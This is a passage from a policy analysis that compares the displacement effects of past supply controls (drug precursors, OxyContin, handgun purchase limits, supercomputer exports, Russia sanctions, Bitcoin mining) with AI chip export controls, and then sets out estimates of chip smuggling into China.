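Mexican producers then turned to a method based on phenyl-2-propanone (P2P), which doesn't need pseudoephedrine. GAO describes the resulting methamphetamine as typically about half as potent as the kind made from pseudoephedrine, but the method suits large-scale production. *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation among people injecting* reports that most methamphetamine available in the United States by 2010 was made from P2P, and that newer versions of the method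 give higher purity. The number of methamphetamine samples seized in the United States rose by 75% between 2014 and 2019.

This history supports the chip industry's argument about Huawei that controls can backfire. Producers who lost their preferred ingredient first accepted a worse substitute, but within about a decade they were supplying more of the drug than before. A study that ended after two years would have missed that growth. This doesn't prove that the controls caused the growth, since demand was also changing and Mexican organisations had other reasons to expand.

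The Czech Republic had a different market, with many small producers. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market and Public Health Indicators in the Czech Republic*, found no clear reduction in the market or in non-fatal poisonings after the country controlled the ingredients. They did find that organised crime and foreign nationals played a growing role, but a study of one country over time can't show how much of that the controls caused.

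Controls on drug ingredients have a mixed record. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls and classed 14 as effective and 23 as ineffective. The effects lasted from a few months to seven years. The ineffective controls covered chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small producers, or left suppliers free to find new sources and routes. These counts give a minor rule in one state the same weight as a national ban. About a quarter of the studies also had a high risk that some other event had influenced the results.

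### OxyContin and heroin

The opioid studies cover a different kind of control, a change to the product itself. OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that people often misused by crushing or dissolving the tablets to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer replaced the tablets with a version much harder to crush. Patients could buy it as before, so this was closer to selling a weakened chip than to limiting how many chips someone can have.

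Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states where many people had misused OxyContin before its tablets were reformulated in 2010 with states where few had. Heroin deaths rose faster after the reformulation in the states with more misuse. The researchers estimate that the new tablets could explain as much as 80% of the increase in heroin deaths after 2010. The main weakness is that the states may have differed in other ways. If heroin dealers were already expanding where many people misused painkillers, the study could attribute some of their effect to the new tablets.

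*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) finds that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and that heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Heroin deaths grew more where people already had better access to heroin and painkillers. Overall, one heroin death replaced each painkiller death that the reformulation prevented. The timing suggests a link, but death certificates often don't identify the drug accurately, and the heroin supply was changing during the same period.

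Heroin deaths could replace painkiller deaths one for one even if only some users switched. If heroin were three times as deadly per user, the number of deaths would stay the same if a third of users switched. The displacement rate would be 33%, but the control would have no net effect on deaths. A chip control could have a similar problem if the few buyers who find another supplier are the ones a government worries about most.

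### Logs that doctors had to read

Most US states also run prescription drug monitoring programmes, databases of the opioids and other controlled drugs that each patient has received. Their main purpose is to expose "doctor shopping", in which a patient gets overlapping prescriptions from several doctors. In the early programmes, doctors didn't have to look patients up, and few did. Some states later required them to.

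*The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) compared programmes that doctors had to check with programmes they could ignore, using claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for people who are over 65 or disabled. Programmes that doctors could ignore had no measurable effect. Where doctors had to check, the share of patients who got opioids from five or more doctors fell by about 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by about 15%. The effects were stronger where doctors had to check in a broad range of cases, not only when they were suspicious.

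These results cover mostly older and disabled people, and insurance claims don't include prescriptions paid for in cash. Even if patients see fewer doctors, deaths may not fall. Kim (2021), in *Must-access prescription drug monitoring programs and the opioid overdose epidemic*, found that heroin deaths increased after states made the check compulsory. Heroin and fentanyl were also spreading in those years, so it is hard to know how much of the increase the rule caused.

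A chip registry could easily become like the voluntary programmes, with complete records that nobody looks at before approving a sale. Requiring distributors to check a buyer's total before they ship works against a buyer who uses one identity with many sellers, but it doesn't help much against an organiser who recruits many buyers. The pseudoephedrine systems checked totals automatically and still failed, because each recruit's total was legal. To deal with organisers, someone would also need to ask what each buyer wants the goods for, as a doctor does before writing a prescription.

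### What carries over to accelerators

Accelerators have far fewer buyers than cold medicine, which helps the regulator. The pseudoephedrine system had to process 15.5 million purchases a year in 11 states, while the estimated chip sales for 2026 could fill at most 19,400 orders of more than 1,700 H100s. Officials can look into the purpose of a few thousand orders. Smurfing would also be harder, because a student with a driving licence can buy cold medicine but can't plausibly order $19 million of servers. Smurfing would be easiest for buyers who need only a few dozen chips, and they are the least likely to train a large model.

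Addiction probably makes displacement higher for drugs than for chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe demand for methamphetamine as inelastic, meaning that people buy nearly as much when the price rises. AI developers may want chips just as badly, but their budgets limit how many they can buy. A developer with $150 million can buy 6,000 H100s at $25,000 each, but only 2,000 if a smuggler charges three times as much. Such a buyer counts as displaced, but the control has still cut the compute it can buy by two thirds.

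Like advanced chips, the methamphetamine ingredients pseudoephedrine and ephedrine were made in only a few factories. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which relays reporting by the Portland Oregonian, puts the number at nine worldwide. This concentration helps explain why closing two suppliers had such a large effect in 1995, but it didn't stop methamphetamine producers from later getting the same chemical from pharmacies or adopting a method that didn't require it. The equivalents for chips are second-hand accelerators and accelerators from a maker outside the control, so a small number of factories makes control easier only while buyers can get neither.

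Drugs are also used up, whereas chips last for years. An inspector can therefore check a chip log against the machines, but can't check a log of cold medicine against pills people have already taken. A sudden loss of supply, like the one in 1995, would also hurt chip users much less at first. A developer that could buy nothing after the end of 2025 would still have all its machines a year later, though it would have fallen behind. If it had owned 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it would own about 0.4% of the 53 million sold by the end of 2026.

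## What happened with handguns, supercomputers, exports to Russia and Bitcoin mining

Handguns and computers, like AI chips, stay useful for years, so buyers can rely on existing ones when a government restricts new sales. Virginia limited how many handguns a person could buy, and the United States set a performance threshold for computer exports. Western governments later tried to keep sanctioned goods from reaching Russia through its neighbours, and China's ban on Bitcoin mining led owners to move large numbers of specialised computers abroad.

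### One handgun a month in Virginia

In the early 1990s, a pistol that cost less than $100 in a shop could sell for $300 to $600 on the street in a city with strict gun laws. Traffickers paid people with clean records to buy guns in Virginia and drove them north. Federal agents traced 41% of a sample of guns seized in New York City in 1991 to Virginia dealers.

In July 1993 Virginia barred everyone except licensed dealers from buying more than one handgun in any 30 days. The law exempted the police, security companies and people whose gun had been stolen. Anyone else who wanted more had to give the state police a reason and pass a stricter background check, so the rule worked like a licensing threshold set at one gun. One convicted trafficker had used several hired buyers to collect about 150 handguns. Ten buyers would have needed 15 months to do that under the new law.

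The Virginia State Crime Commission's *Study on Virginia's Law on Handgun Purchase Limits* (1996) found that the law caused little trouble for lawful buyers. In the first two years, the police received 830 applications to exceed the limit, most of them from collectors, and turned down 8%. Before the law, about 6% of handgun sales had been for several guns at once. The 830 applications were 0.2% of the 436,547 firearm checks that the police made in those two years (a total that includes rifles and shotguns). Most people who would have bought several handguns together therefore seem to have bought them one at a time, given up, or bought them through private sales, which the limit did not cover.

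The main evaluation is Weil and Knox's *Effects of limiting handgun purchases on interstate transfer of firearms* (1996). Both worked for a group that campaigned for gun control. They took 14,606 guns that police had recovered and federal agents had traced to dealers in the Southeast, and compared Virginia's share of those bought before the law with its share of those bought after.

| Where police recovered the gun | Virginia's share, bought before | Virginia's share, bought after | Odds ratio |
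|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | 27% | 19% | 0.64 |
| Five north-eastern states | 34.8% | 15.5% | 0.34 |
| New York | 38.2% | 15.3% | 0.29 |

The odds ratio compares the number of Virginia guns per gun from the other southeastern states. For the north-eastern states:

Before: 1,103 ÷ 2,066 = 0.534

After: 142 ÷ 777 = 0.183

Odds ratio: 0.183 ÷ 0.534 = 0.34

The odds fell by 66%, though Virginia's share fell by a less dramatic 55%.

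We can't tell from either figure whether traffickers gave up or bought guns in another state. Suppose that, before the law, 348 of every 1,000 southeastern guns reaching the Northeast came from Virginia and 652 came from other states. If the law stopped some traffickers and nobody switched states, Virginia's number would have to fall to about 120 for its share to reach 15.5%, and the total would fall to about 772. If every blocked trafficker switched, Virginia would supply 155 guns and the other states 845, and the total would still be 1,000. Virginia's share is the same in both cases, but the displacement rate is 0% in the first and 100% in the second. The National Academies' *Interventions Aimed at Illegal Firearm Acquisition* makes this objection to inferring substitution only from where guns were bought, and Weil and Knox had acknowledged that displacement needed more research.

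Some traffickers evidently did switch. The Virginia State Crime Commission noted that Georgia had become the leading source in the Southeast and that multiple purchases there had reportedly increased since Virginia's law. Virginia remained the largest source for neighbouring Washington, at about 30% of traced guns in 1994. This fits the wider pattern that *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities* (Knight, 2011) found in trace data, in which crime guns flow from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, mostly over short distances.

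A later federal law had a similar effect in Chicago. The Brady Act of 1994 extended mandatory background checks on handgun buyers to states that had not required them, including Mississippi, which had supplied many of Chicago's crime guns. According to the National Academies, that supply dried up, but Illinois dealers then supplied a larger share of the city's crime handguns, and the share of homicides committed with guns did not fall.

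Paul Blackman of the National Rifle Association, the main gun owners' lobby, rejected the Virginia evidence. He told the commission that trace data are not a random sample of crime guns, and that federal agents had moved their investigations to other states after the law passed, though he offered no figures. Such a move could explain part of the fall, because agents who start from a suspected dealer know where a gun was sold before they trace it, while a police officer who recovers a gun in New York does not. Blackman added that nobody knew whether traffickers had bought fewer guns in Virginia or had just hired more people to buy one each. If they had hired more people, the law also made traffickers harder to detect, because dealers had to report multiple sales to the federal government and someone who buys one gun a month never appears in those reports.

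The effect may not have lasted. Connection Newspapers' *Guns from the South* reports that it had worn off by 2006. Virginia repealed the limit in 2012, and NRA-ILA (2017), the association's lobbying arm, argued that the law could not have been working, since the number of New York crime guns traced to Virginia did not jump afterwards. But if the effect had already faded, there would have been little to reverse. (Virginia brought the limit back in 2020.)

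Handguns, like accelerators, are compact and sell for much more in places where they are hard to get. But the existing stock of guns is much larger relative to annual sales. The National Academies estimated that there were about 258 million privately owned firearms and that 4.5 million new ones were sold each year, so a trafficker who couldn't buy new guns could draw on a stock equal to 57 years of sales. For accelerators, estimated sales in 2026 alone make up more than 60% of all the compute ever sold, so a limit on new chips would affect most of the supply within a year or two.

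### Supercomputers and a threshold that had to keep moving

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of powerful computers, which are useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. By the 1990s the rules measured computing performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a rating calculated from a computer's specifications, much like TPP. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised the threshold for classifying a computer as a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 2,000.

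Officials then wanted a more principled way to set the threshold for export controls, and *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study, worked one out. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), restates the three premises behind the control: that some important military problems can't be solved properly without such computers, that some countries of concern have the skills to work on those problems, and that the machines have features that make them controllable.

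A threshold that satisfies these premises can't be lower than the performance of machines that are too common to control, or higher than the performance that the military applications need. If common machines become faster than those applications need, no threshold can meet both conditions.

In 1995 it still seemed possible to set a useful control threshold. According to GAO's (1998) review, the 1995 study placed important national security applications at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or above. It concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 would cost too much, become less and less effective, and burden the industry for little return. From January 1996, exports to about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military buyers.

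GAO found that the study had too little evidence for its claim that computers below the line could not be controlled. Few foreign companies, GAO found, could supply them. The distinction between civilian and military buyers also failed early, when American companies sold computers to two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and told officials to inspect the machines after delivery.

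Ordinary computers soon reached these thresholds. The licensing threshold for civilian buyers in China and Russia rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. That is a 27-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every 15 months. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* had already called fixed thresholds obsolete in 1991.

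The applications, however, did not need more computing power just because computers had improved. A weapons simulation that needed 10,000 MTOPS in 1995 still needed about 10,000 in 2002, when the threshold was 19 times as high. By the logic of the 1995 study, the lowest threshold officials could enforce was now too high to cover such applications. Officials could still deny other countries the best machines, but they could no longer prevent the uses that had justified the original threshold.

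Besides faster processors, clusters of ordinary computers helped undermine the export controls. In 1994 engineers working for NASA connected 16 personal computers to make a cheap parallel computer, and many laboratories copied the idea. If a desktop computer is rated at 500 MTOPS, a buyer who wants 7,000 MTOPS can order 14 from any shop and connect them, without any exporter selling a machine near the limit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, defines high-performance computers as either single machines or clusters of easily available ones. GAO concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective because they applied to individual machines and could not stop countries from linking many uncontrolled ones.

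Clusters were only a partial substitute for supercomputers. Fourteen machines on an office network have the combined rating of a 7,000-MTOPS supercomputer, but they lose much of their speed on problems that require them to exchange results constantly. An AI training run slows down in the same way when a developer spreads it over several sites.

Nobody seems to have measured how often buyers who were refused a supercomputer turned to clusters or foreign machines instead. India is the best-known case. After the United States refused to sell it a Cray supercomputer in the 1980s, the Indian government founded a centre to build its own, and by 1991 the centre had a machine made of standard British processors. India got its supercomputer several years late and had to write much of the software itself. It also gained engineers who knew how to build the next one, and the chip industry warns of the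 same outcome today.

The 1990s controls were easier to get around in one respect than those on accelerators, because they applied to finished computers but not to the processors inside, which were also used in office machines. US rules now apply to the accelerator itself, and the remote-access rule adds up the chips in linked data centres, so chips spread across many connected machines still count towards the total. But in the 1990s Washington's only serious competitor in supercomputers was Japan, and the two governments had an agreement on exports, which they renegotiated partly on the basis of the *Building on the Basics* (1995) study. Washington has no such agreement with China about Huawei's exports.

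### Goods that disappeared on the way through Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union banned exports to Russia of goods in more than 2,000 customs categories, including semiconductors, pumps and ski suits. Britain, the United States, Japan and others imposed similar bans. Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan did not. They belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks.

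Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, a public lender, have followed this trade through monthly customs data. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) simultaneously compares sanctioned goods with other goods, trade before the sanctions with trade after them, and exports to Russia or its neighbours with exports to the rest of the world. A boom in Kazakhstan's economy should have raised its imports of all goods, so an extra rise in sanctioned goods is a sign of another cause.

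Direct exports from the EU and Britain to Russia more than halved. The fall was about 80% steeper for sanctioned goods than for others, according to *The Eurasian roundabout*, an earlier version of the study. Meanwhile exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose by an extra 20% to 45%. The new routes appeared within two to four months.

About half of the unusual exports to these countries never arrived. On paper, for example, an Austrian machine travels by road through Russia to Armenia. Austria records the export but Armenia never records an import, so the machine presumably stayed in Russia. This method doesn't require a front company with a warehouse in Armenia, and the economists could detect it only because both countries publish trade figures. Malaysia has no records of who imports AI chips, so this kind of check can't be done there for individual companies.

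Chupilkin and colleagues found much less of this trade with neutral countries that border the customs union without belonging to it, such as Georgia. They attribute this to the border posts there, which record whether the goods have left. They found only weak evidence of another trick, misdescribing goods as similar legal ones, such as passing off an industrial X-ray machine as a dental one.

Extra exports of sanctioned goods through the three neighbours, including goods lost in transit, made up for only about 10% of the fall in direct exports, although they replaced far more for hundreds of individual products. The Institute of International Finance, a banking association, similarly concluded that rerouting made up for only part of the lost trade for most Western countries, according to IntelliNews' *Exports from the West to Central Asia boom*.

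China and Turkey mattered more. The bank's chief economist gives the example of diesel trucks (Javorcik 2023). European exports to Russia fell by $102 million, while Chinese exports between May and August 2022 were $362 million above their usual level. That is about $3.50 of additional Chinese sales for every dollar that European sellers lost, which is too high to be a useful displacement rate. The Chinese trucks may also have replaced those of other foreign makers that had left, and wartime demand may have been higher.

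Sanctions worked less well on the goods Russia's military needed most. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks a short list of "battlefield goods" such as microchips and communications equipment. Russia's imports of them dropped sharply in the spring of 2022 and then recovered. From January to October 2023 they were worth only about 10% less than before the invasion, while imports of a broader group of components important to the military were still down by 29%. Missile makers had more reason to look for a new route than buyers of consumer goods such as ski suits, so the displacement rate for the military goods was much higher than the average for all sanctioned goods.

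But those figures are in dollars, and Russia was paying more. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the average price of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for the same types of goods sold elsewhere. Some of the difference may reflect better models within a category. Still, if all of Russia's suppliers had raised their prices by even 50%, then 10% less spending would have bought 40% fewer goods:

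0.90 ÷ 1.50 = 0.60

Later enforcement made some difference. In February 2023 the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) through Russia, and the extra trade with the neighbours began to shrink, slightly faster for these goods than for others. This trade had also grown less in products that traders usually finance through banks, probably because banks feared being punished themselves. A chip buyer who needs a loan for $150 million of servers would face the same reluctance from banks. However, IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* describes a rise in 2025 in shipments of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan.

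AI chips are also small and valuable, and they too travel through trading companies in third countries. But a missile maker needs modest numbers of cheap components that thousands of distributors stock, while an AI developer needs thousands of matching accelerators with fast connections between them, and only a few companies can supply those new. China also has no customs union with Malaysia or Singapore, so a smuggled server has to cross at least one customs border.

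### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin "miners" run computers that repeat a single type of calculation, and whoever first finds a valid answer receives newly issued bitcoins. The computers use specialised chips that have no other practical use. In early 2021, nearly half of the world's mining took place in China. The government announced a crackdown that May, and by late June the main mining provinces had cut off the miners' power.

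Researchers can make an unusually accurate estimate of how many calculations all miners together make per second, because the Bitcoin network publishes how difficult the current problem is and when someone solves it. This figure fell from about 180 quintillion in mid-May to around 90 quintillion in early July, and was back at its old level in December.

The location of the machines is much harder to establish. The best-known estimates come from the Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge. It works with a few mining pools, through which miners share their income, and assigns the pools' members to countries by their internet addresses.

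| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |

China's recorded share of Bitcoin mining was zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September. That was about 30 quintillion calculations per second, as if 300,000 of the better machines then on sale had been switched on within a month. The Cambridge researchers think many Chinese miners had kept working covertly, using proxy servers to appear to be in other countries, and stopped hiding their location when the danger seemed to have passed. Covert miners also used electricity from outside the public grid and spread their machines over many small sites.

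If China had a little under half of the world's mining capacity, the halving of the world total suggests that almost all Chinese miners really did stop for at least a few days in early July. Many then probably restarted machines they had never shipped abroad, some of them behind proxies, so their return was more gradual than the Cambridge figures suggest.

There are other reasons to distrust these shares. The participating pools accounted for only about a third of world mining, and members of other pools may have behaved differently. The estimates also gave Germany and Ireland sizeable shares although neither had many known mines, so some miners in China or elsewhere were probably using German and Irish internet addresses. A timed reply from the chip itself would be harder to fake than an internet address, which is easy to disguise.

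With total Bitcoin mining in mid-May set at 100, China had about 44 (its share had slipped since April) and other countries had 56. At the turn of the year, the total was back at roughly 100, with 21 in China and 79 elsewhere. China had lost 23 units and other countries had gained 23. This doesn't establish that displacement was complete, because mining might have grown without the ban. The next table shows how much that possible growth affects the estimate.

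| Growth without the ban | Capacity stopped in China | Extra capacity elsewhere | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 − 21 = 23 | 79 − 56 = 23 | 100% |
| 10% | 48.4 − 21 = 27.4 | 79 − 61.6 = 17.4 | 64% |
| 25% | 55 − 21 = 34 | 79 − 70 = 9 | 26% |

A shortage of new machines in 2021 would have slowed growth, which makes the higher rates more plausible. The market for AI chips is growing faster than Bitcoin mining was, so a researcher who only checked whether compute had returned to its old level would overestimate displacement by even more.

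Moving was expensive for the miners. Their machines earned nothing while in containers or without a site that had enough power. Kazakhstan, where many went first, ran short of electricity that autumn and cut miners off in January 2022. Miners who had always been outside China profited, because the network issues bitcoins at a roughly constant rate and half as many machines were now mining them.

The Bitcoin mining case shows that owners can move warehouses full of computing hardware between continents within months if other countries will host it. AI data centres are harder to move because they need fast internal networks, better cooling and more reliable power, while a mining machine works alone and needs only a slow internet connection. Running a finished AI model for customers is closer to mining in this respect than training a large model is.

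China had also banned Bitcoin mining without trying to keep the machines in the country, and owners were free to export them. A government that restricts chip purchases is usually trying to prevent such exports. The world's total AI compute also can't be measured from a public network, so if the same thing happened with AI chips, outsiders might not notice the fall or the recovery.

| Control | Displacement found | Cost to users | Likeness to AI chips | Difference from AI chips |
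|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's handgun limit | Some traffickers moved to other states; rate unknown | Paperwork for collectors; possibly more hired buyers for traffickers | A limit on quantity per buyer | Huge stock of second-hand guns |
| Supercomputer thresholds | Clusters and home-built machines; rate unknown | Delay and extra work on software | A threshold based on a paper rating | Ordinary processors could replace the controlled machines |
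| Exports to Russia | About 10% through three neighbours; far more for battlefield goods | Much higher prices from Chinese sellers | Resale through third countries | Many sellers of small, cheap components |
| Bitcoin mining ban | Total recovered in seven months; rate between about 26% and 100%, depending on assumed growth | Months of lost income, moving costs | Computing hardware that needs sites and power | Export was legal, and each machine works alone |

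## How much AI compute has moved through smuggling and overseas rental

Researchers have to use indictments, customs records, advertisements and interviews with smugglers to estimate how much compute Chinese companies have obtained despite US controls. Nobody publishes AI data comparable to the Bitcoin network's public data, which is enough to estimate how much computing power miners are using.

Researchers have studied two channels, smuggling and overseas rental. Smuggling, which means moving restricted chips into China without a licence, breaks US export law. Renting chips that stay in another country was generally legal until November 2026, and some of it still is.

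### Smuggling before and after October 2023

Until October 2023, Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle chips, because they could legally buy Nvidia's A800 and H800, which were almost as good as the unrestricted versions. Gregory Allen, an AI policy analyst, told the House science committee that there is no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before that month. Industry sources told him that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024. That summer, journalists from The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

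The timing suggests that the loss of a close legal substitute pushed buyers towards smugglers, although demand for H100s was rising everywhere in those months. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had predicted more smuggling because the US performance limit was fixed while chips were improving, so a growing share of the chips in circulation would be worth smuggling (CNAS 2023).

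The same think tank published the first widely used estimate two years later. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave a quantity, they offered about 1,200 chips per listing for complete servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS (2025) called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two brokers can advertise the same batch. Using press reports as well as the listings, CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range from roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

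### How to build an estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains the most detailed attempt so far to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips at each of these points and compared the results.

Epoch AI's count of chips leaving the supply chain starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations involving Super Micro and Megaspeed make up about 90% of that total. Epoch AI then lowers the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never reached China, and raises it to account for the many cases that investigators and journalists miss.

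A simplified version shows how this works. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to China, so take three quarters. It allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did, so take half. Then apply its typical 20% reduction for inaccurate reports:

Super Micro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 56,000

All other cases: about 30,000

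Total: 192,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, the true figure is about 612,000 (153,000 ÷ 0.25). Epoch AI's own median estimate is 530,000. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number and records the results.

The 25% detection rate affects this estimate far more than any other input, and nobody has measured it. A rate of 80% gives an estimate of 190,000 and a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million, which is almost the same as Epoch AI's 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based the rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities detect roughly a quarter to a third of cases. It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but the share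 of cases detected could be very different from the share of chips detected. If investigators find most of the billion-dollar schemes and hardly any of the small ones, they might already know about most of the smuggled chips.

Smugglers also try to avoid detection. Allen cites an investigation by The Information, which found that some copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines before an inspection.

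At the Chinese end, the estimate multiplies the number of sellers by what each one sells. For 2024 Epoch AI follows the 2025 CNAS study and assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives:

75 sellers × 1,565 chips ≈ 117,000 chips

Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so the total would be about 143,000. But it could be anywhere from under 8,000 chips, if there were 38 small sellers, to 1.8 million, if there were 150 very large ones. Both extremes are unlikely because sellers will vary in size, but the range of possible totals is still wide. For 2024 and 2025 together, the simulation of resales gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, and combining it with the estimate of diverted chips gives 660,000.

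### Comparing the estimates

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, contains a third estimate. Epoch AI converted all three estimates to the same units. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

| Estimate | Year of smuggling | Chips | H100-equivalents | Range in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
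| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling in 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips and 54% higher in H100-equivalents. The gap is larger in H100-equivalents because the chips in Epoch AI's estimate are more powerful on average. Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled that year were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

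The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from the think tank's study, and Epoch AI based much of its model of the Chinese market on the same study. A single case can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment, although no more chips had been smuggled in the meantime.

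Customs data offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so importers there have less reason to hide shipments than exporters in Malaysia do. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 90,000 H100-equivalents at $35,000 each, or about 180,000 if the servers had the same mix of chips as Super Micro's. Some of the gap may not reflect smuggling, though, because import statistics often record where a machine was made, while export statistics often record where it was sent. If Malaysian-built servers were sold through Hong Kong, China could count them as imports from Malaysia while Malaysia counted them as exports to Hong Kong.

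C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or about 0.5 per cent of the value of the alleged Super Micro purchases. The real total is probably much higher, because the search covered only six months of government records and counted only shipments whose documents named the chips, which careful smugglers would avoid doing.

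### What replaced the H20

The displacement rate can be applied to smuggling in the case of the April 2025 H20 ban, because the number of chips the ban stopped is known fairly well. Chinese companies had bought about 1.5 million H20s in roughly 14 months, or 320,000 a quarter. The H20 is a weak chip, so this amounted to only about 48,000 H100-equivalents a quarter.

The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips in the three months after the ban, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. That is over 90% of what the ban stopped, but only an increase over earlier smuggling can count as displacement. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had already delivered about 52,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2024.

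Epoch AI's total for 2025 averages 120,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, or 70,000 chips. Compared with the end of 2024, the increase was:

In H100-equivalents: 120,000 − 52,000 = 68,000, and 68,000 ÷ 48,000 ≈ 142%

In chips: 70,000 − 56,000 = 14,000, and 14,000 ÷ 320,000 ≈ 4%

The same data give a displacement rate of 4% or 142%, depending on the unit. On paper, one B200 is about as fast as 17 H20s, so smugglers could replace the lost compute with very few chips. Neither figure is very reliable. The H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running trained models, so H100-equivalents understate what buyers lost. The 2025 average also includes the months before the ban. Smuggling would probably have grown that year anyway because Blackwell chips had just become available, and we can't estimate by how much without an unaffected market for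 comparison. Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July, and China then limited imports itself, so the US ban wasn't the only reason legal sales stayed low.

### Training moves to Singapore and Malaysia

The largest Chinese developers could also legally rent computing power overseas. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore to bypass China chip bans*, cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance had been steadily moving the training of their newest models to Southeast Asia since April, when Washington restricted the H20 chip. Singapore and Malaysia were among the main locations. The companies signed leases with non-Chinese operators, who kept legal control of the machines.

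Alibaba and ByteDance turned to a close substitute, as research on crime displacement would predict. They increasingly used Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model for its users) but preferred Nvidia's for training.

DeepSeek was an exception. It could still train in China because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans. It had shifted its purchases to an earlier date instead of another country, so a researcher who looked only at sales after the bans would have missed them.

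Some of the training would have moved abroad without the April restriction. According to Techzine's account of the same report, people involved said that demand for training capacity was growing faster than Chinese data centres could meet it. The H20 was also built more for inference than for training, so losing access to it is unlikely to be the only reason companies trained abroad. The reports are good evidence that training moved abroad, but weaker evidence of how much of that move the restriction caused.

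### How much compute Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate put rental alongside the other sources of China's compute:

| Source | US law in April 2026 | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | Legal when sold | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | Illegal | 452,000 | 193,500–1.345 million |
| Chinese-made chips | Mostly outside US records | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
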